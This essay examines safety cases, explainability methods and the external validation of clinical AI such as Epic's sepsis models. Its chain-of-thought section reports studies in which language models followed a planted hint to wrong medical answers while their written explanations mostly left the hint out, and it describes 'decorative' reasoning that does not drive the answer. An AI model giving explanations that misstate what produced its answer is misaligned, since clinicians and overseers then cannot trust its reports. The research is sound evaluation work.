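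The supplier's model is only part of the product. The standing instructions sent with each question and the filters that block certain answers can also change what a doctor sees. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) recommends recording changes to all three and tracking how often the model's answers contain invented facts or omit real ones.

### Adding explanations to the safety case

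Robert Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, makes those recommendations as part of a larger proposal to add post hoc explanations to England's standards. He suggests five checkpoints:

- While identifying hazards, developers look at which inputs the model relies on most.
- During validation, they check whether its reasons for individual predictions make clinical sense.
- Clinicians test whether they can understand and use the explanations.
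- Before release, the safety case records how the explanations support the controls.
- After release, the hospital watches for changes in which inputs matter most.

The checkpoints use the existing documents, so a safety officer wouldn't have to write new ones.

Gigiu illustrates them with a simulated sepsis model. An analysis of its inputs shows that it gives too much weight to age and white cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The developers record this as a hazard because the model might miss unusual cases. They then retrain the model until the weights are better balanced.

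No hospital used this model, so the example shows how to fill in the documents but not that the checks would find a real fault. Better-balanced weights aren't evidence of safety either, because the retrained model could look more sensible and still miss as many patients. The developers would have to count the missed patients before and after retraining. Gigiu regards explanations only as supporting evidence, alongside tests of performance and safety. That makes the proposal reasonable if the explanations are accurate enough to be worth the staff's time.

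### Paperwork, staff and proof

Safety cases have failed badly in other industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that already had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became a box-ticking exercise. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* warns that the same could happen in hospitals, especially if the wrong people write the safety cases or write them at a distance from everyday practice.

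Defenders of safety cases can reply that a good hazard log is hard to complete without practical tests, such as cutting the data feed or calling the alert phone at three in the morning. But a manager in a hurry can still write "staff trained" beside a hazard, so the reply holds only if an outsider checks the evidence as well as the form.

Even conscientious staff may find hazards they have no power to remove. Liberati and colleagues studied clinical teams who wrote safety cases for their own services, and the problems were often beyond the control of front-line staff. Some teams used the document to ask senior managers for more support. Such a request may well have been useful, but it doesn't show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

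A small hospital with 200 suitable patients a month would need almost a year of silent mode to reach 2,300, and may have nobody with time to analyse the results. Participants in NHS England's focus groups widely supported lighter requirements for lower-risk products, and NHS England has asked whether standard templates and protected time for safety officers would help. Small hospitals using the same software for similar patients could also pool their silent-mode results. Each would still have to check its own phones and staffing, but it could do this with a night-time drill, which doesn't require thousands of patients.

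The most serious weakness of safety cases is that nobody has proved they reduce harm. Sujan, Habli and colleagues called for research into their effectiveness and cost in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases* (2016), and Habli and others ask in *Safety Cases* which research methods could produce that evidence. Safety cases are themselves interventions, and nobody has properly tested them by the standard that Alex John London applies to treatments.

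The effect of safety cases is hard to isolate, partly because serious accidents are rare and industries usually adopt safety cases along with other reforms. *The development of safety cases for healthcare services* (Sujan et al., 2015) argues that hospitals may need to adapt the method and that both staff and regulators need training in it. Adaptation and training might make safety cases work better, but the argument for them is not evidence that safety cases work.

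The individual checks don't depend on that proof. Silent mode can measure how many patients a model misses, and a drill can show whether anyone answers the phone, even if the hospital never writes a safety case. Nobody has yet proven that turning the results into a formal argument prevents more harm than having the same staff spend that time on the wards. Hospitals could test this by running the same basic checks at every site, introducing safety cases for sepsis alerts at some sites before others, and comparing how long patients without alerts wait for treatment.

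## Do explanations show what the model did?

Gigiu wants hospitals to use post hoc explanations as evidence about a model, which makes sense only if the explanations describe the model accurately. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output. Faithfulness is separate from usefulness. A clinician may make no sense of a faithful explanation, yet be persuaded by an unfaithful one because it gives the reasons she would have given herself.

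*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues, much as Rudin does, that no explanation can be completely faithful to an opaque model. But a partial explanation can still be right about what it reports, for example that lactate raised the score or that the network used the left lung. Researchers can test such a claim by changing the lactate value, the lung in the image or the network itself and checking how the output changes.

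### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If f(x) is the network's score for pneumonia and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map shows the size of ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

Part of an image can be important to the score even if changing it slightly has little effect. If a large white patch has already pushed the score almost to its maximum, making the patch slightly whiter barely changes the score, and the map may leave the patch uncoloured.

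Grad-CAM, a popular method in radiology research, builds its heatmap from a late layer of the network instead of from the pixels. That layer contains many small grids, each recording where in the image the network found a certain pattern. The computer weights each grid by its effect on the score, adds the grids together, drops the negative values and stretches the result over the image. In a typical network that takes images 224 pixels wide, each grid has 7 by 7 cells, so one cell covers a square 32 pixels across. The smooth red patch that a doctor sees is therefore too coarse to outline a small nodule.

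In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a test of explanation maps that needs no doctors. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so the maps should change too. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which look sharper, stayed almost the same because the method mostly traces edges in the picture. On a chest X-ray it could draw neat ribs and lung borders whatever the network had learned. Failing this test is a good reason to reject a method, but passing shows only that its maps depend on the weights in some way. In 2021 Nishanth Arun and colleagues ran this and other tests on eight methods using chest X-rays, and every method failed at least one.

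In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues measured how well maps from seven methods overlapped radiologists' outlines of ten conditions on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did worse than other radiologists who marked the same films, especially when the abnormality was small or had a complicated shape.

The outlines show where the disease is, though, which may not be what the network used. If a network detects COVID-19 from the letter "R" at the edge of the film, a faithful map highlights the letter and scores badly. A map that always highlighted the lungs would score better but hide the problem. A low score could therefore be due to a fault in either the map or the network.

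A stricter test uses a network when researchers already know what it relies on. In 2022 Adebayo and another group of colleagues planted artefacts in training images, such as a small tag or a blurred background, so that the networks came to depend on them. They then tested whether several kinds of explanation would reveal this dependence to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, particularly for artefacts that are hard to see, such as the blur. Some maps also highlighted an artefact that the network wasn't using.

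Heatmaps helped expose the COVID-19 shortcuts, but a highlighted letter on an X-ray is easy to recognise. A heatmap that highlights something obviously irrelevant is therefore a good reason to investigate, while highlighted lungs are much weaker evidence that the network is sound, because several heatmap methods would highlight them whether or not it is.

### Shapley values

Most risk scores use a list of inputs instead of an image, and the usual explanation is a chart showing how many points each input added to the score. The points often come from Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley invented in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players.

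Suppose a sepsis model gives a younger patient with normal lactate a risk of 5%. High lactate alone raises the risk to 15%, and old age alone raises it to 10%. An older patient with high lactate has a risk of 40%. The computer shares out the extra 35 points by adding the two findings in every possible order:

- If lactate comes first, it raises the risk from 5% to 15%, which is 10 points. If it comes second, it raises the risk from 10% to 40%, which is 30 points. The average is 20.
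- If age comes first, it adds 5 points. If it comes second, it raises the risk from 15% to 40%, which is 25 points. The average is 15.

The chart would show lactate +20 and age +15, which added to the starting 5% make 40%. For n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v is the model's prediction using only the inputs in the set. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 46 inputs, the number in Caruana's pneumonia model, there are about 70 trillion sets, so software usually works from a sample. Faster exact methods exist for some models, including trees.

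The credits always add up to the right total, but very different models can produce the same credits. Model A in the table is the one described above. Model B adds 20 points for high lactate and 15 for old age, whatever else is true of the patient.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 5% | 5% |
| High lactate only | 15% | 25% |
| Old age only | 10% | 20% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |
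| Credit to lactate for the patient with both | 20 points | 20 points |
| Credit to age for the patient with both | 15 points | 15 points |

In model A, 20 of the 35 extra points appear only when both findings are present, and the Shapley method gives 10 of those points to each finding. The chart doesn't show this. A doctor who wanted to know what model A would predict if this patient's lactate were normal might subtract lactate's 20 points from the 40% prediction and get 20%, but the model would predict 10%.

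She cannot tell from either figure what would happen if she treated the lactate, just as she could not from the terms of an additive model. A treatment that removed lactate from the blood without restoring oxygen to the tissues would lower the model's prediction but leave the patient just as ill. The credits also do not show that lactate caused the illness, because the model learned only that the two tend to occur together.

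The calculation also needs predictions from incomplete information, which most models can't make. Software usually fills the gaps with values from other patients, and the result depends on which patients it uses. Suppose a model uses only lactate, though the record also contains breathing rate, and its average prediction is 10%. Patients who breathe fast tend to have high lactate, so the average prediction among them is 20%. One patient has both fast breathing and high lactate, and the model gives her a risk of 40%.

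If the software fills in a missing lactate from other patients who breathe fast, adding the patient's breathing rate raises the prediction from 10% to 20% when it is added before lactate and doesn't change it when it is added after. Breathing rate gets the average, 5 percentage points of credit, even though the model doesn't use it. If the software fills in the lactate from all patients, breathing rate correctly gets no credit. But this method can create impossible patients, such as someone with three hospital stays in the past year and none in her life, and the model was not trained on such patients. A hospital that buys a product with these charts should ask the supplier which method it uses.

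A similar method works on images. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used it on chest X-rays, covering different combinations of regions in each image and crediting each region with its effect on the output, with a limit of 1,000 evaluations. They chose the method over Grad-CAM because an earlier comparison found it did better on medical images containing shortcuts. The method has the same difficulty with missing information, since an X-ray with covered regions looks unlike a normal one, which alone may change the output.

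### The reasons a language model writes

A language model can write out reasons for its answer, which researchers call its chain of thought. These read like a doctor's reasoning, so readers may easily assume that they led to the answer. Researchers can test this by changing something and checking whether the reasons and the answer change together.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, all released in 2025, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The models had to give up to five reasons for each answer and support each reason with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

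That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a good doctor might not change her answer either. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and large bubbles inside his white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited disease called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. Without the words "silver hair", a doctor could still recognise the disease from the blood cells. A model could likewise use every clue in the question and still keep its answer after losing any one of them. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing reasons one at a time gives only a lower bound on their influence.

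The researchers also found that blanking out a quotation was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to make a right answer wrong, which they consider likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT-5's correction rate is based on only the eight questions it had originally got wrong. Overall, blanking out quotations made all three models slightly less accurate.

Their experiment with hints is more convincing. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. Gemini chose that option 85% of the time, Claude 80% and ChatGPT 74%. Without the hint, the models had been right on roughly nine questions in ten, so the hint must have caused most of these errors. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that left it out would have seen medical reasons for a wrong answer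 and no sign that a hint had produced it. A mistaken diagnosis in an old hospital note might have the same effect, though they didn't test this.

Not everyone accepts hint tests as a measure of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply that argues, judging by its title, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can be right about everything it includes, but if it omits a line that reversed the answer, it leaves out the fact a doctor would most need to know. Afolabi and colleagues also counted mentions with a word-matching rule, so they may have missed some subtle ones.

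Another of their experiments tested whether models favor option B after seeing examples in which B was always correct. Earlier language models could develop this bias, but the three 2025 models almost never did, so their explanations had no such influence to mention or omit.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited clinical facts in questions and checked both the models' reasoning and their answers. They tested 14 models released by the end of 2025, mostly small ones that anyone can download. In one question, they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic". Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, kept writing about the acute illness and chose the same drug. Other edits changed the patient's age or sex, or turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever". Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers had stored, 73% of these edits produced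 no mention of the new fact and no change of answer.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that keeping the original answer was defensible in 98.5% of them. It is more troubling that the models didn't mention the new fact, but a model might have taken it into account and still reached the same answer.

Xu and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In one, they cut the model's written reasoning short, deleted a step or replaced a key word, then let the model continue to an answer. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-4o stayed at 85%. In the other, nine of the models answered without writing any reasoning, and the typical model did about as well. The models could still read the whole question in both tests, so they could have worked out the answer again from that. The tests show that these models could do without the written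 reasoning, but don't quite show that they ignored it when it was there.

The researchers call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what did. Decorative reasoning can be medically correct, and a doctor could compare it with what she knows, as she would a textbook paragraph. This would let her check the answer, but she would learn nothing about how the model reached it.

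Some edits changed the model's answer, and both clinicians judged 10 of 75 changed answers harmful. In one case, the model reclassified a patient with signs resembling sepsis as non-urgent after the researchers changed a demographic detail.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found a similar pattern outside medicine. When models other than GPT-4o reversed an answer, their written steps stayed very similar and only the final attribution changed.

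This evidence doesn't establish how faithful a hospital assistant is when it summarises a chart or discusses a patient. The medical experiments used multiple-choice questions, and the models in the larger one were mostly small and old. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning, and recommends tests that use free text and follow a patient over time. It also explains that a checklist can't fill this gap, because an examiner can mark every step of an explanation as correct and complete even if none of those steps produced the answer.

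### AMIE's reasoning traces

Google's AMIE writes a structured analysis of the patient before it recommends treatment. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports a test of a version built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, in which actors played patients over three visits. Specialists judged 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 72% of the plans from primary care doctors.

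Liévin and colleagues warn that the written analyses may contain "latent errors". They give examples of the analyses but no error rate, because they left a full count to future research. Nobody can yet say how often AMIE reached a good plan after a mistaken analysis. The researchers list these errors among the problems Google has to reduce before AMIE is ready for real care, and they suggest adding a component that criticises the analysis as AMIE writes it.

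If a good plan followed a mistaken analysis, the patient could still benefit, but the mismatch would suggest that at least part of the analysis had no effect on the plan. Reading the analyses would then be a less reliable way to check the plans.

AMIE also cites clinical guidelines for many of its recommendations. The software allows only citations that fit a set format or list, which helps to prevent invented references but can't ensure that a guideline supports the advice. A citation also doesn't show where the advice came from. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* explains that AMIE writes four draft plans without the guidelines, then merges the drafts into a final plan with the guidelines available. A recommendation could therefore come from a draft and have its citation added during the merge.

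A doctor can still check whether the cited guideline supports the recommendation, so the citation is useful even if it doesn't record AMIE's reasoning. But it won't help her notice anything missing from the recommendation. The supplement includes a plan for an invented patient with an undiagnosed adrenal tumour, and the researchers point out that the plan left out genetic testing, which might have been appropriate.

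### Reading a network's internal features

The experiments above change what goes into a model and observe what comes out. Researchers can also examine the numbers in between. When a network reads an X-ray, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list, h, as a sum of simpler parts:

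h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here b is a constant. Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, which researchers call a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in this image, which is never below zero. There may be thousands of features. During training, the computer minimises

(error in rebuilding h)² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ),

where λ sets the penalty for using features. The penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that only a few features describe any one image. Researchers then collect the images in which a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "pacemaker", often with the help of a language model.

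In 2024 Ahmed Abdulaal and colleagues applied this method to a network that reads chest X-rays. Their paper, *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, is named after the rough number of features they needed for each image. They drafted reports by combining descriptions of the active features. A radiologist could read 15 named features in a minute. But people or software choose the names by looking at examples, so a feature called "pacemaker" might actually respond to any metal wire. Even a correctly named feature might have no influence on the diagnosis.

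A group at Microsoft tested that influence in 2025 on MAIRA-2, the company's research model for drafting chest X-ray reports. They found features for things such as pacemakers, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts. They strengthened or weakened a feature inside the model and read the new report. If the fluid feature does what its name suggests, strengthening it should make the report mention fluid. Some features changed the report as expected, but others did not. This matches the earlier finding that, in models with a layer of named concepts, changing a concept did not always change the output.

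The method is still far from clinical use. Both groups worked on archived X-rays, and no doctor used the features to make treatment decisions. The autoencoder never rebuilds the layer perfectly, so whatever it leaves out could also have affected the report. A hospital can try the method on a product only if the supplier shares the network's internal numbers, which few suppliers have much reason to do. Suppliers could use the method themselves before a product goes on sale. If a developer found a feature for the letter "R" in a network meant to detect pneumonia, she could add the letter to some X-rays, remove it from others, and measure whether the diagnosis changed.

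## Does a tested model work at the next hospital?

A network that relies on the letter "R" in X-rays can pass every test on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, then fail at a hospital that marks its films differently. Researchers usually check for this through external validation, which means testing the model on patients from somewhere else. These tests have exposed some badly flawed models, but the results depend heavily on which patients and alerts the researchers count.

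### Networks that recognised the hospital

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones. Knowing where an X-ray came from was therefore enough to make a good guess at the diagnosis, and sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.86.

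The network reached 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two places but only 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University. The researchers also trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time, apparently helped by the metal markers that radiographers use to show left and right. That doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the same clue. But in another test, the researchers chose training X-rays so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. The pneumonia network then did better on new X-rays from those hospitals and no better on Indiana's, as we would expect if it had learned to recognise the hospital.

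Developers of early COVID-19 detectors had a similar problem. They often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another, so a network could use any difference between the collections to predict who was infected. In 2021 Alex DeGrave and colleagues reported that a network trained this way had an AUROC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same collections and about 0.70 on X-rays from elsewhere. The same study found that networks relied on letters in the images and on how the patient was positioned.

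An outside test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the outside hospital. Sourget and colleagues, who applied Shapley values to chest X-rays, also looked for shortcuts more directly by covering part of the image. On a large Spanish collection of chest X-rays, networks trained on whole images did better with the medically relevant region hidden than with only that region visible. Results on photographs of the eye were closer to what a sound network would produce, though one collection may also have contained a shortcut.

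Covering the lungs doesn't remove every legitimate clue, since the outline of the covered area may still show the size of the heart. So a score above chance on a masked image is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. The test takes little effort, though, and a hospital could run it on a product without access to the network's internal numbers, if the software accepts edited images.

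### Epic's first sepsis model

Shortcuts also occur in risk scores, where they are harder to spot because every input looks medical. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic built the model, a regression it kept secret, on data from three health organisations it did not name.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

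Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently, and Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and hospitals bill in different ways. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study, objecting that a higher alert threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. That is true, but the model had already missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and would have missed more at a higher threshold.

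The timing matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and she then gets an alert for something she already suspects. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured its effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They scored the first model three times, each time excluding more of the later predictions.

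| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that staff were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. That row comes closest to measuring what a hospital wants from an alert, because in 85% of sepsis stays, staff had acted before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

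Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, because early in a stay the record also has less information for any model to use. Kamran and colleagues built a plain regression that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and past visits, but no orders, and its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model over the same step, so more than half of the Epic model's loss might have had nothing to do with antibiotic orders.

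Rudin's argument for readable models applies well here, because hospitals could not read this model even though it was simple enough to read. An intensive care doctor who saw antibiotic orders on a list of its inputs could have asked how the alert would help someone who had just ordered antibiotics.

Results also varied between hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient visits and stays at nine hospitals, which found that the first model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems very sick patients have. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the same model in two county emergency departments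 in Texas. The alert appeared in about 5% of visits at a threshold score of 6, which the Michigan hospital had also used. Emergency visits and hospital stays aren't directly comparable, but a manager who had planned staffing using the alert rate from one setting would have badly misjudged the rate in the other.

### A more complex model that did better

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, an opaque model made of boosted trees that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. They set each system's threshold so that the model would find 60% of patients with sepsis.

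| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of stays with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to find 60% of them | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis stays left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

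The first version ran silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Epic's second version, the opaque one, did better at every system and every threshold. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

It is much less clear that the model's opacity made it more accurate. In one release, Epic changed the kind of model, the definition of sepsis it was trained on and the handling of antibiotics, and added local tuning. None of these studies included a readable additive model with the same inputs and local training data, which would separate the effect of the kind of model from the other changes. Rudin's weaker proposal would have required Epic to report that readable model's accuracy. Additive models matched boosted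 trees in Caruana's studies, so a readable sepsis model would not necessarily be less accurate.

In a 2021 journal editorial, some critics feared that hospitals would find more complex tools too difficult to check for themselves, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Several large health systems have since checked the second version of Epic's model, and all of them had researchers to do it.

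Two features of the four-system study make the model look slightly better than it is. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. The researchers left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases are counted as missed, the model found about 42% of all sepsis cases there, not 60%. Many of these patients were probably already being treated, so a late alert would have done them little harm. The second version was also the one sending alerts during the study, so extra tests on flagged patients may have made it look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed since the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

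### Good ranking and many false alarms

At the threshold in the table, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. The AUROC is a poor guide to this share because it doesn't account for how rare the condition is. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four, but a slightly smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon. For every 1,000 stays, Oregon's alert would flag about 38 patients with sepsis and roughly 110 without it, while MetroHealth's would flag about 11 with sepsis and roughly 40 without it.

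A hospital that copies its neighbour's alert threshold may get different results, because the same score can mean different things at different hospitals, even when the product has the same name. At Emory, a threshold of 37 caught 60% of sepsis cases. Michigan would need a threshold of 14 to catch the same share, so it would catch fewer at 37. If Emory used 14, it would get many more alerts than it needs.

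Part of the variation comes from where patients fall ill. In the emergency department, 72% of sepsis cases began at Emory, compared with 39% at Michigan. The model seems to be better at identifying patients who arrive with an infection than those who develop one on a ward. Dutta and colleagues tuned the second version for their Massachusetts hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.90 for predictions made in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

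An overall AUROC can also hide weaker performance on difficult cases. In Massachusetts, two-thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Many of these patients had complaints that nobody would mistake for sepsis, and each one the model ranks below a sepsis patient raises the AUROC. The AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who are the patients a ward nurse looks after.

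The result also depended on how sepsis was defined. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores on the same patients against three official definitions and got AUROCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. The highest came from the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, which counted only 1.2% of visits as sepsis. When they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC under the definition used to train the model fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Removing predictions made after cultures or antibiotics did not cause a similar drop. The second version may therefore still get some of its accuracy from a doctor's first suspicion of sepsis, though Wong and colleagues saw a much smaller loss at their four systems.

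### Counting stays or counting predictions

The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so a single stay can produce hundreds of predictions. Researchers can check whether the model ever flagged the patient in time, which gives one result per stay, or whether each prediction was right. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both for 31,951 stays and emergency visits at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. The hospitals were running the model's second version silently, without local tuning.

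The AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers counted per stay, with six false alerts for every true one at a threshold of 25. It was 0.62 when they counted per prediction, with 24 false alerts for every true one. It fell to 0.53 when they also muted the alert for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals do to spare their staff repeated alerts.

A hypothetical patient shows how the same scores can produce such different results. She develops sepsis 20 hours after arriving. The model scores her every hour, and her score is above the threshold at hours 10, 11, 15 and 16.

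| Method | Correct alerts | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result per stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each prediction, looking eight hours ahead | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| The same, with an eight-hour mute after each alert | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The first method counts a success because her highest score in the eight hours before sepsis passed the threshold. The second counts the alerts at hours 10 and 11 as false, because sepsis was still more than eight hours away, and counts six of the eight scores from hours 12 to 19 as misses. In the third, the alert at hour 10 silences the next three alerts.

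The first method has a further bias. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else they used the highest score of the whole stay. Nurses don't know in advance when sepsis will begin, so they couldn't pick out those eight hours, and the method does not count any earlier false alarms for those patients. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alarm, because they stayed a median of less than five hours, compared with almost seven days for those with it.

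But the second method can be unfair to the model. The alert at hour 10 came ten hours before the invented patient fell ill, and it might have been the most useful of the four if it had led a nurse to watch her more closely. The effect of muting also depends on how staff respond, because losing the later alerts matters a great deal if they dismissed the first one but not much if they acted on it. Tuttle and colleagues accept that neither way of counting settles the question. A hospital that wants to put patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay should look mainly at results per stay. If it expects a nurse to go to the bedside after each alert, results per prediction better reflect her work.

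The Tufts drop is also unusually large. In Massachusetts the tuned model scored 0.89 per visit and 0.84 per prediction, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction when they looked 12 hours ahead. Lack of tuning could account for some of the difference, but it is unlikely to be the only cause, because the untuned model did about as well per stay as the tuned ones. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour since admission and averaged them. This method compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay, so a pattern such as sepsis being most common soon after arrival can't raise the score. The hourly figures are also unstable because there are few cases in the later hours. The 0.62 comes from one hospital group and has not been peer reviewed, and it needs to be repeated elsewhere before anyone treats it as the model's true accuracy.

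### A model that travelled well

Sepsis Watch, a deep network from Duke University in North Carolina, did well at other hospitals without any local tuning. Its developers trained it on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015, and Duke has used it since November 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at all four, despite the different state, the gap of five years and the pandemic.

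This is good evidence against the idea that an opaque network must fail when it moves to another hospital, but it is narrower than it looks. The four departments belong to one health system, Summa Health, and several of the researchers work at Duke, which built the model. They used past records and only the first 36 hours of each visit, which cover the kind of sepsis that Epic's model also handles best. Their definition of sepsis required a blood culture order, so they counted only cases that a clinician had at some point suspected.

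False alarms were again common. The preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports that when the model was set to catch 60% of patients with sepsis, 16% to 24% of alerts were correct, depending on the department. An eight-hour mute was already in place. The department with the highest AUROC, 0.96, had the lowest share of correct alerts. Raising that share to 20% would have meant catching only 27% of its patients with sepsis. Correct alerts came three and a half to five hours early on average.

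No one has run Duke's Sepsis Watch and Epic's second version on the same patients, so Sepsis Watch's higher AUROC in Ohio doesn't show that it is the better model. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department in Massachusetts, almost as high.

### The average for Epic's models

A 2026 meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health in New York pooled the results of 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction models, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports average AUROCs of 0.65 for sepsis, 0.70 for unplanned readmission and 0.79 for the Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an emergency move to intensive care. No model scored above 0.79, and three, including the sepsis and readmission models, fell below the range that Epic had reported.

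Epic replied that most of the studies tested its first-generation models, and pointed to the four-system study as independent confirmation of the current one. That is a fair answer for sepsis, since the Northwell search ended in August 2025, before the four-system study came out, but it doesn't address the readmission model. The 0.65 also remains relevant, because more than 100 organisations were still using the first sepsis model as of August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

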